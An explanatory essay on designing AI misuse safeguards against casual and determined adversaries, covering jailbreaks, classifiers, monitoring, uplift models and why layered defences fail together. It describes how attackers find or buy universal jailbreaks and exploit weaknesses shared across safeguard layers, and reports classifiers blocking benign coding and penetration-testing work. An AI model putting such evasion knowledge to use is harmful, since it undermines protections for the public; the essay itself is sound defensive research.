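# Designing AI Safeguards for Casual and Determined Adversaries

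## Who misuses AI systems and what safeguards can do

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people. It ranges from fake sexual images and fraud to computer intrusion and help with biological and chemical weapons. A safeguard is any measure that stops, slows or detects misuse of a system that people can already use. Developers can choose from several kinds, but each costs money, causes delays or leads to refusals for people who meant no harm. How strong a safeguard should be depends a good deal on who is trying to get past it, and these people vary widely.

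A teenager who wants a chatbot to make a fake nude picture of a classmate has a free evening and no special skills, and he will probably give up if the system refuses two or three times. An attacker who wants the same chatbot's help growing a dangerous pathogen has set aside a year. The attacker expects refusals, keeps notes on them and rewords the question. A safeguard that stops the teenager may delay the attacker by only an afternoon.

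### Persistence, skill and resources

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) examines how the published safety policies of twelve AI developers describe the people they want to stop. Some policies offer only labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". The start-up Magic gives an unusually specific description of an attacker who has the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate and spends three months and $1 million worth of computing on an attack. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe any attackers.

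Zhang would replace the labels with six attributes: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For safeguards, these reduce to three traits. Persistence is the willingness to go on after failing. Skill is what a person can already do without help. Resources are money, equipment and colleagues. Persistence differs somewhat from Zhang's "time horizon", which measures how long someone pursues a goal, because a patient person may still drop the chatbot after one refusal and go to a library.

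Skill also includes two kinds of expertise, one in the harmful field itself and one in handling language models. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, treats them separately in its draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give output that its safeguards exist to block. A person can have either kind without the other, as with a trained virologist who is bad at jailbreaking or a teenager who is good at it but knows no virology.

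A determined adversary, meaning someone who keeps trying after repeated failure, need not be rich or well organised. Zhang cites an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. In a separate set of 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, a quarter of the plans took more than 285 days and another quarter took 20 days or fewer. The two sets cover different people and include only plots that went far enough to leave a record.

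Four kinds of actor mark out most of the range.

| Actor | Persistence | Skill | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser | Stops after little effort | Little; can copy a jailbreak that others have published | A consumer account |
| Determined novice | Weeks or months, through repeated failure | Little in the harmful field; may learn to jailbreak | Savings and household equipment |
| Organised criminal | As long as the work pays | Competent at fraud or intrusion | Partners, rented servers, a budget |
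| Expert group or state | Months or years | Expert in the field, in AI or in both | Laboratories, staff, millions of dollars |

A novice is anyone without expertise in the harmful field, so the teenager is one too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) sets out how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of large-scale harm low, and it uses the word more narrowly. Its novice is an individual with almost no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Something counts as a misuse attempt only if this person spends more than two weeks on it. That rule excludes casual misusers, so it is reasonable for a paper about catastrophe but unsuitable for counting cases of fake nudes.

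AI also helps different actors in different ways. The security company Irregular distinguishes in its *Threat Models* between AI that increases an attacker's expertise and AI that increases the scale of an attack. A technical person who isn't an expert might become able to run an attack from start to finish. A cybercrime group can already do much of this, but AI lets it, among other things, send more fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient.

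Real people will not fit neatly into the table's categories. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who has a university laboratory, several months, under $1,000 and only basic experience with chatbots. Another is a gang of five with up to $1 million, good technical skills in AI, little knowledge of its targets and about a week to act. Both could be described as "moderately capable", but a developer who tested its safeguards against that description would learn little about how well they work against either.

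### What a developer can deploy

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples and ratings until it tends to decline harmful requests. This works mainly against casual misusers, who ask more or less directly and give up when refused. It is weak against more patient misusers, because a model that declines a plain request may answer a disguised one. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's survey from the GPT-4 period, mentions users who switched to another language or presented a dangerous question as part of a script for a play.

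Most jailbreaks work only on a narrow range of requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts them by what they yield. A minor jailbreak yields something that was probably harmless anyway, a narrow harmful one yields a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one works across a wide range of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy procedure for turning any question into one the model will answer as fully as it would without safeguards. Breadth matters most to people like the plotter, who needs help with many of the steps in a long project. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, government testers say they found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried, though the effort varied from minutes to hours.

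Classifiers are separate automated systems that check whether a request or an answer should be allowed through. Clymer and colleagues describe an input classifier that checks each request before the model receives it and an output classifier that then checks the request and the answer together. An attacker has to phrase a question so that the model answers it and neither classifier blocks it. These classifiers are mainly meant to stop determined novices, who have time to look for a jailbreak but may lack the skill to find one that gets past the model and both classifiers. They also stop some casual misusers who get past refusal training by pasting in a trick from the internet.

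Monitoring after the fact looks for patterns across many conversations. It can detect a harmful task that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces, which checks on single messages tend to miss. It does little about the teenager, who has already received his picture or been refused by the time anyone looks. It is better suited to people who have to return repeatedly, especially organised criminals, whose business depends on volume. Clifford notes that monitoring reduces privacy, but that software can partly address this by reporting broad patterns of misuse without staff reading individual conversations.

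Account bans penalize users whose misuse is detected. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system in which repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, with a human reviewer referring the worst cases to the police. Bans most affect determined novices, because they fail often as they persist and each failure leaves evidence. Bans do little if a user can open a new account in a minute.

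Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" rules, slow a banned user's return and attach a name to the account. A lone novice with something to hide has good reason to fear these checks. A criminal group that can get other people's documents has less reason to fear them, and a state has even less.

Managed access gives the strongest capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. In June 2026, Anthropic did this with two versions of one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive computer security work. Of all these measures, managed access addresses expert attackers most directly, because it does not depend on stopping them during a conversation. To use Mythos 5, they would have to become a trusted partner, corrupt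 one, or steal the model.

Preventing theft of a model requires a different kind of security. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, examined what it would take to protect weights from increasingly capable attackers. It concluded that standard methods and off-the-shelf products could not yet protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. So even managed access can't be expected to stop the most capable attackers.

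If a developer publishes a model's weights, its classifiers, monitoring, bans, identity checks and managed access don't cover downloaded copies, because these safeguards run on the developer's servers. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but further training can remove it. Clifford cites a study that did this to several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. Removing it takes some skill, but the person who does so can share the altered model with people who have none. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the developer also can't fix a weakness after release, because it no longer hosts the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might still work after release, and the Institute reports early evidence that it does, but also doubts about how precise the technique can be. Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on other models can achieve, since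 a frustrated user may switch to an open-weight one.

### Harm that adds up and harm from one success

A teenager making fake nudes and a plotter trying to release a pathogen differ in the harm they cause if they succeed, as well as in how hard they try. Fake nudes and scam messages do cumulative harm. Each act hurts somebody, and the total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of acts. Releasing a pathogen that spreads does single-event harm, where one success may do more damage than all other misuse combined. Computer crime includes both kinds, from everyday fraud to an attack on a power grid.

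If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and people make 10,000 attempts to produce fake nudes, about 100 succeed. The people in those pictures are still harmed, but the developer has prevented 99% of the harm, provided that the blocked users do not get their pictures elsewhere. Others can also act against the images that get through. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, point out that social media companies can detect such images and stop them from spreading, and that the law can punish those who make them.

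For single-event harm, the useful number is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt fails with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for 10 attempts, 50% for 69 and 95% for 300. A person with a year to spend can make 300 attempts in a week, and 300 people who try once each make the same number.

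A safeguard can block most attempts and still often fail against an attacker who keeps trying. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of only about 7% per attempt. A developer could then truthfully report that its safeguards block about 93% of attempts, even though about half of sophisticated attackers get through within ten tries.

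Attempts are not really independent, so the formula can err in either direction. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than it predicts, while one who keeps running into the same obstacle does worse. A 99% block rate also depends on which attempts were counted. After Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how the system would hold up against unreported methods, which a determined adversary will look for.

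Causing a catastrophe takes much more than one forbidden answer. Suppose an attacker needs twenty separate answers and each request has a 1% chance of getting through. On average that takes 2,000 requests, of which the safeguards block 1,980, and a developer that watches for repeated blocks should close the account long before the attacker finishes. If a ban follows the fifth blocked request, the chance of getting even one answer out of that account is about 5%. A 99% safeguard can therefore help a lot against catastrophe if failed attempts set the attacker back, but not much if the attacker can keep retrying without consequence. A universal jailbreak undermines this protection because the attacker can search for it using harmless test questions, or buy it, and then ask all twenty real questions with few blocked requests for anyone to notice.

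### The cost to everyone else

A developer could respond by blocking anything that looks remotely dangerous. Anthropic went partway in that direction with Fable 5, setting its classifiers to block many requests it believed were probably benign. This safety margin was larger than for any earlier model. The new classifier that followed the Amazon report flags even more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic also blocks penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's system with permission to find its weak points, because the model cannot distinguish their work from a crime.

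Restrictions that prevent misuse of AI systems can also block legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". In their example, a ban on any text about violence would stop some harmful writing but also stop a student from analysing a violent novel. They think even blunt restrictions can be worth having when the possible harm is severe enough, but that narrower measures are better otherwise.

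Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks a model to imagine that a thousand different people have sent the same message and to choose the reply that would be best as a policy for all of them. Under this approach, the model would refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others, but it would answer other requests even if most senders meant harm, because they could do little damage with the answer or because the other senders would benefit a lot.

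The exercise settles how to respond to a given message but doesn't cover what the senders do next. If one sender in a million is dangerous, a refusal turns away 999,999 harmless people, most of whom presumably give up as readily as the teenager does. The dangerous sender may be the only one who tries again. A developer therefore has to decide which of the four actors a safeguard is meant to stop, and how many legitimate requests it is worth refusing to stop that actor.

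## Models of how added effort reduces harm

Most safeguards add friction to misuse without making it impossible. Friction is the time, money, effort or risk of exposure added to what a harmful act already involves. To choose between a safeguard that takes ten minutes to get past and one that takes seven hours, a developer needs to know how much harm the extra time prevents, which can't be worked out from the times alone. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, says that what is missing is a threshold on measured effectiveness, tied to a given level of risk. Setting that threshold requires a model of how people respond to added effort.

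### The uplift model

Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's chance of causing harm. Clymer and colleagues convert it into expected damage per year in the safety case that the Institute helped write. They estimate the damage misusers would do if the developer had never released its assistant and the damage they would do with the assistant released and guarded, then subtract the first from the second. The calculation has seven inputs.

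| Symbol | Meaning | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f_T(t) | How common it is for someone to invest time *t* in an attempt | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time *t* with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time *t* with an unguarded assistant | Expert judgement and tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
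| *Q* | Requests that a novice makes per unit of time to an unguarded assistant | Expert judgement and the same capability tests |
| E(r) | Time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | Tests of the safeguards |

Without the assistant, the expected damage is

R(none) = a · D · ∫ p_none(t) · f_T(t) dt

The integral is an average. It takes the chance of success after each possible length of time and weights it by how many people would invest that long. With the guarded assistant only the success curve changes:

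R(post) = a · D · ∫ p_post(t) · f_T(t) dt

The uplift is U = R(post) − R(none).

The published equation for R(none) mistakenly uses p_pre, the success curve with an unguarded assistant, instead of p_none. Both the definitions and the accompanying description of this step, an estimate of existing risk with no assistant deployed, require p_none. Safeguards can only lower success from the unguarded level, so the equation as printed could never give a positive uplift, and even an assistant with useless safeguards would appear to add no risk.

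Clymer and colleagues derive p_post from the unguarded curve with one rule:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, someone who makes *Q* requests a day needs r/Q days to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the same requests take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards, and produce the same progress. Each point on the success curve therefore shifts to the right by the evasion time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice makes three useful requests a day and that sixty of them, over 20 days, give a 10% chance of success. If evading the safeguards for sixty requests takes another 30 days, the novice reaches 10% on day 50, and a novice who gives up on day 40 never reaches it.

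To estimate evasion time, the developer pays a red team to attack its safeguards. Each member tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, in any order, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 against what the model would have given without safeguards. Some members are faster than others, so E(r) is a probability distribution over times. The developer doesn't ban red-teamers' accounts in the main test, since that would keep them from looking for jailbreaks. Instead, it adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received, based on how long a separate team needed to get around the identity checks.

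### Where the assumptions fail

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative.

- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and attempts begin evenly through the year.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
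- Novices ask a guarded assistant the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unguarded one, and just take longer.
- They aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

The two-week minimum is reasonable for a novice starting from nothing, but much less so for an expert who lacks only two or three answers. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to justify where a handful of requests can lead to great harm. The fixed daily number of requests is less of a problem, because a developer can set it to the most anyone could make.

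Counting only the time an attack takes overstates the barrier for a determined adversary with savings, who can buy a jailbreak instead of searching for one. This is why the hypothetical developer in the safety case offers to buy jailbreaks on black markets when they are cheap enough for a novice. The formula also understates deterrence because it omits fear of the police, which may stop someone who has plenty of time.

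Attempts aren't independent, because jailbreaks spread. Once one person posts a universal jailbreak, the time needed to evade safeguards drops for everyone at once. This changes how much damage a bad year can bring, which is the main worry with catastrophes. It doesn't by itself invalidate the estimate of expected damage, since expected values add whether or not the attempts are linked.

The fixed number of attempts is a bigger problem. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of computer attacks in which AI can change the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. Following their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they estimated each factor without AI, had experts adjust it for a given level of AI ability, and combined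 random draws from those estimates into a range for the total risk. The AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine models. All four factors contributed, and neither low-level nor high-level attackers consistently benefited more.

Some of those estimates came from software imitating experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The disagreement among their human experts may be more useful. Nine security specialists working through one scenario differed far more over numbers of attackers, attempts and damage than over chances of success, partly because probabilities can't exceed one and counts have no upper limit. But *a* and *D* multiply everything else in the uplift model, so a tenfold error in the number of attempts causes a tenfold error in the estimated risk.

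The assumption that people ask the same questions in the same order suits a novice following a plan, but a determined adversary can ask the assistant whatever it will answer and take the blocked questions to a textbook, a colleague or another model. If evasion takes long enough, the rule that shifts the curve puts p_post below p_none, so the guarded assistant would seem to make the world safer than no assistant at all, because people waste weeks on it. Some novices might waste that time, but an adversary who notices that jailbreaking takes more time than it saves will drop the assistant. A cautious developer should therefore never let p_post fall below p_none for a determined adversary.

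A determined adversary may not have the same success curve as a novice, and a model with a single pair of curves averages over such differences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of AI's effect on biological threats, recommends separate estimates for each kind of actor. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but physical work still holds them back. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to put the same information to use. States may gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a small improvement can matter more when they have specialists and advanced laboratories to exploit it.

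Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if the safeguards suddenly fail. Novices begin attempts at random times, and on a chosen date a universal jailbreak appears. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress. The program finds the point on the unguarded curve with the same chance of success and moves the person along that curve. Across many runs, the risk was level before the jailbreak, climbed quickly afterwards and settled at a higher level. It passed the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. The hypothetical developer gives itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access, so it acts before the risk reaches the threshold.

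The three months depend on example settings and exist only because the simulated attempts are slow. The simulation tracks each person's chance of success but not what the person still lacks. An adversary who bought equipment and practised the manual steps while waiting for a jailbreak may need only the AI's answers, and could finish much sooner. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, although a widely reported one might well attract more. They accept that a month is too slow a response if a jailbreak would let someone do large-scale harm within days.

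### One safeguard and two populations

In the uplift model, casual misusers differ from determined adversaries in their distribution of patience, f_T(t). To illustrate the effect of this difference with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 casual misusers are willing to spend an average of half an hour each, and 100 determined adversaries an average of 500 hours each. Assume patience in both groups is exponentially distributed, so that the share of a group still trying after *c* hours is e^(−c/m), where *m* is the group's mean. The example uses two evasion times that UK government testers have measured on real models, about 10 minutes and 7 hours.

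| | Still trying after 10 minutes | Still trying after 7 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 casual misusers | 71,653 (72%) | 0.08 (almost none) |
| 100 determined adversaries | 99.97 (about 100%) | 98.6 (98.6%) |

Raising the evasion time from 10 minutes to 7 hours stops nearly every casual misuser and one or two of the determined adversaries. This could prevent most of the harm or hardly any of it, depending on how much harm each group does. Suppose each casual misuser who gets through does one unit of harm, and each determined adversary who gets through does *H* units on average, counting those who fail at a later step as zero.

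| *H* | Total harm at 10 minutes | Total harm at 7 hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71,753 | 99 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 81,650 | 9,861 | 87.9% |
| 1,000 | 171,620 | 98,610 | 42.5% |
| 1,000,000 | about 100.04 million | about 98.61 million | 1.4% |

With 10 minutes of added effort, the two groups do equal harm when *H* is about 717. Above that, the hundred determined adversaries do more harm than the hundred thousand casual misusers, and as *H* rises, the same improvement in safeguards removes a smaller share of the total harm. An *H* of 717 is not extreme. An adversary with a one in ten thousand chance of killing a million people causes a hundred deaths in expectation, and few people would rate the harm of an ordinary scam message at even a thousandth of that.

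The returns on extra friction also shrink quickly. Raising the friction from 10 minutes to 20 removes about 20,300 casual misusers, while raising it from 7 hours to 8 removes, on average, about a quarter of one person across both groups. Halving the determined group by friction alone would take about 347 hours. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, reaches a similar conclusion about export controls and rules on renting computing power. In his framework, each actor weighs the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, so a higher cost changes the decision only for actors who were close to indifferent. In the example, almost nobody who remains at seven hours is close to giving up.

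After four hours, about 34 casual misusers and 99 determined adversaries are still trying, so anyone who remains is probably determined. Developers can therefore treat long effort as a sign of determination if they keep records across many requests.

Real misusers' patience may not follow an exponential curve. If some casual misusers are hobbyists who enjoy beating a filter and will spend a weekend on it, seven hours of added effort will deter fewer casual misusers than the table suggests. The example also leaves out casual misusers who give up searching and copy someone else's jailbreak, which takes them two minutes regardless of the evasion time the red team measured.

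### Time that evasion takes from the attack

Friction can also hinder people who never give up. An adversary with 500 hours who spends some of them on jailbreaks has fewer left for the attack.

When the cost comes only once, the combined effect is simple to calculate. Suppose evasion takes *E* hours in total, patience is exponential with mean *m*, and the adversary makes no progress until the safeguards are out of the way. Then

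∫ p_pre(t − E) · f_T(t) dt = e^(−E/m) · ∫ p_pre(t) · f_T(t) dt

where the integral on the left starts at *E* and the one on the right at zero. A one-off cost of seven hours leaves 98.6% of the determined group's unguarded risk, with both quitting and lost time already counted. Under an exponential distribution, people who have lasted seven hours have as much patience left, on average, as the whole group had at the start. For them, losing seven hours out of several hundred is a small setback.

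Safeguards reduce harm much more when an adversary must work to evade them on every request rather than only once. Suppose an adversary has 500 hours and, without safeguards, would make one request for every seven hours of work. Suppose also that the early steps are useless without the late ones, so his chance of success without safeguards is only 2% after 250 hours but 10% after 500. If he finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours, he has 493 hours left and, on a smooth curve through those points, about a 9.7% chance. If every request needs its own seven hours of evasion, each stage takes twice as long, so he makes only 250 hours' worth of progress and his chance falls to 2%.

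Suppose that 500 hours without any AI would have given him a 4% chance. Under the shifting rule, the guarded assistant leaves him worse off than no assistant. If he realizes this in time, he works without it and has a 4% chance. The safeguards have then removed all six percentage points of uplift, but the risk that existed before AI remains. A developer that wants this result has to prevent evasion from becoming a one-time effort, which means finding and closing universal jailbreaks before adversaries have used them for long.

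### Attackers who need to make a profit

Organised criminals are determined in a different way, because they persist only as long as the work pays. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why most internet users seem to come through each year unharmed, even though a single weakness could ruin any user whose attacker was willing to try everything. A criminal who attacks millions of people has to make money on the whole operation. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a criminal into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth.

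Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, states this as a condition: the average gain per attack must exceed the average cost. The average includes failed attacks, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Stolen passwords are hard to cash in because banks can reverse most transfers. By one estimate Herley cites, a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

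Herley separates attacks that take barely more effort as the number of targets grows, such as mass phishing, from attacks that take work for each victim. Criminals who carry out the second kind have to choose their victims well, and good victims are hard to spot when they are rare. Suppose one person in 100 is worth attacking, and an attacker who picks out targets is right 90% of the time. With the same clues, he would be right only about 0.9% of the time if one person in 100,000 were worth attacking. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, so a criminal who works victim by victim does best to ignore nearly everyone.

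Friction in AI safeguards therefore hurts a profit-seeking attacker most when it recurs with every use. Suppose a scam message earns two cents on average and costs a tenth of a cent to write and send. A fraudster who spends seven hours on a jailbreak, valued at $30 an hour, and then sends a million messages has added about 0.02 cents to the cost of each, so the scam is still profitable. If every message took three cents' worth of extra effort, the scam would lose money and he would stop. Herley mentions an old proposal to charge a tiny sum for each email, which relies on the same arithmetic.

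AI weakens this protection by making the labour cheaper. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that labour mattered because there were always more vulnerabilities than attackers could exploit. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) roughly estimates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and building the attack. Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with ten million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have mostly left small programs alone. If language models cut the fixed cost far enough, it becomes worthwhile to attack small programs and to research personal details such as the names of victims' dogs. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) also predicts that automation will reduce the time and manual effort behind each attack, and that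 defenders will benefit more slowly. Safeguards that make the AI slower or more expensive to misuse restore some of the cost of attacking.

The argument doesn't cover someone with one fixed goal. Herley restricts it to attackers who want money, and he points out that the profit condition doesn't constrain anyone whose gain is infinite. A plotter who wants to release a pathogen has no average return to protect and can't be tempted by an easier victim. If he fails 99 times and succeeds once, he has what he wanted. Much smaller motives can have a similar effect. Herley describes a journalist at *Wired* whose attackers worked for several hours, got into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. An attacker seeking profit would not have bothered, because there was very little money to be made.

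### Deterrence when attackers differ

Two formal papers from 2026 take up the difference between attackers more directly. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a game in which a defender commits to a level of protection and an attacker, having seen it, decides how hard to look for a weakness. The defender finds and fixes weaknesses before an attack at a rate *m*, and repairs them after a break-in at a rate *μ*. The attacker gains *v* for each unit of time that a break-in lasts, pays *c* for each unit of search effort, and finds weaknesses at a rate *r* per unit of effort. He gives up entirely when

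m · μ ≥ v · r / c

If the defence is below that level, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(m · μ · c / (v · r)).

If a defender has just enough protection to deter an ordinary criminal, an attacker who values access a hundred times more, but is otherwise the same, still breaks in with probability 1 − √(1/100), or 90%. To deter this attacker too, the defender would need a hundred times the product of its rates of finding and repairing weaknesses, for instance by doing both ten times faster. Smaller improvements can make the attacker work harder for a while to stay ahead, but they never raise his chance of getting in.

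Deterring every attacker may not be worth the money. Majumdar and Chavan show that, with the speed of repair held fixed, a defender who isn't already safe should pay for full deterrence only if raising *m* by one unit costs no more than L · c / (2 · v · r), where *L* is the defender's loss per unit of time after a break-in. This limit falls as the attacker's value from access rises, and it grows with the defender's possible loss. It may therefore be sensible to tolerate some everyday fraud, while the loss from a catastrophe is so large that very expensive protection can still be justified. The game fits catastrophes less well in another respect, because it assumes that the attacker's gain grows with the time he has access. Fast repair discourages that kind of attacker, but a plotter who needs only one afternoon's answers loses little if the hole is closed the next morning.

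The same paper shows that testers will almost surely close every weakness in a finite set if they always have some chance of finding each one and their repairs work and last. If the set keeps growing because models accept longer conversations and use more tools, testers will still close each weakness eventually, but some weakness may be open at every moment. A casual misuser is unlikely to find an open weakness, but a persistent attacker can keep searching for one.

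Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, divides attackers into sophisticated adversaries, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model or find a substitute for a restricted one, and opportunistic adversaries, whom small obstacles deter. He asks whether removable safeguards are worth including at all. Leaving aside one-off losses, the answer in his simplest version is yes when

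δ · m > β · f · d + b

*m* is the harm that opportunistic misuse does in a given period, and *δ* is the share of it that the safeguards deter. On the other side of the inequality, *β · d* is the harm that legitimate defenders prevent with the model, *f* is the fraction of their work lost to the safeguards, and *b* is any other benefit that users lose. Sophisticated adversaries don't appear because they remove the safeguards and do the same harm either way, so the safeguards reduce harm only by deterring opportunistic misuse.

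With Commey's illustrative values, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the AI model's usefulness to defenders by 13%. A fuller version of his model gives an open release with safeguards a welfare score of −1.112, compared with −1.955 for an open release with minimal restrictions. He also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Keeping the AI model under the developer's control was the best policy in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. The share of combinations in which it was best fell from 25.3% to 12.9% as sophisticated adversaries became quicker to find substitutes.

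These percentages are shares of combinations of assumed values, not probabilities. Controlled access won in 32.3% of all combinations when Commey widened the input ranges and in 7.7% when he narrowed them. The 62% is also an assumption. If safeguards deter only a small share of casual misuse, the case for including them may fail even with no change in the sophisticated adversaries.

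## When several layers of defence add up and when they fail together

Every safeguard sometimes fails, so developers use several at once, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Suppose a harmful request has to get past three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of such requests, and their misses are independent. The share that gets through is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, the same as with a single safeguard that blocks 99.9%.

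*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general rule: multiply the miss rates of all the layers. It also says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* recommends layers that are "independent and overlapping", and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infection although none works perfectly.

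Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) show how much this matters in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Their subject is training AI systems to be safe, not misuse, but the same arithmetic applies. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the ten add no protection.

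### How a shared weakness cancels the gain

Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a share *s* of harmful requests exploits a weakness that all three layers have, and that the layers miss the remaining requests independently, each at a rate *x*. The share that gets through is

s + (1 − s) · x³

The table keeps each layer's overall miss rate at 10% and changes only *s*.

| Requests that exploit the shared weakness | Requests that get past all three layers |
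|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

A shared weakness that affects one request in a thousand doubles the miss rate, and one that affects one in twenty makes it fifty times as high. A developer who tested the layers separately would measure a 10% miss rate for each layer in every row and could not tell the rows apart. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from accident prevention at the Large Hadron Collider, similarly concludes that when two barriers each rarely fail alone, even a small common cause can account for most of their joint failures.

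Unlike accidents, determined adversaries search for a weakness that all three layers share. An adversary who finds one will use it every time, so the layers will miss close to 100% of his attempts, whatever the average miss rate across users. The table is a better guide to casual misusers, who type whatever occurs to them or copy an old jailbreak.

False positives also add up across layers. Three independent layers that each block 1% of legitimate requests together block almost 3%, but if they all block the same requests, the total is only 1%. Making the layers independent therefore makes the system safer but also more annoying to use.

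### How independent the layers are

Safeguards built separately can still fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that different people had written for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial shared failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Many AI safeguards are language models, so making classifiers more accurate may not make their failures more independent.

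Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
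| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

On a stricter count, which treats passing a case to a human as a miss, any two judges equalled about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers. All four judges equalled only 1.65, and choosing judges from different companies helped little. The rules and one judge together equalled about two.

A layer's own score was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Yang added rules to the rule layer that cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that three judges would have let through. Independence between layers isn't enough either, since the rule layer missed 53% of cases from a field that the original rules didn't cover. The experiment didn't include attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who knew the rules could write something that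 matched none of them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around a small, older open-weight model, using attacks that adapt. One classifier provided nearly all the protection, cutting the attacks' success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference on their own. Without the classifier, the remaining six together let through 57.3% of attacks, more than the 47.3% implied by testing each separately. The best of the six let through 64.7% by itself, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points.

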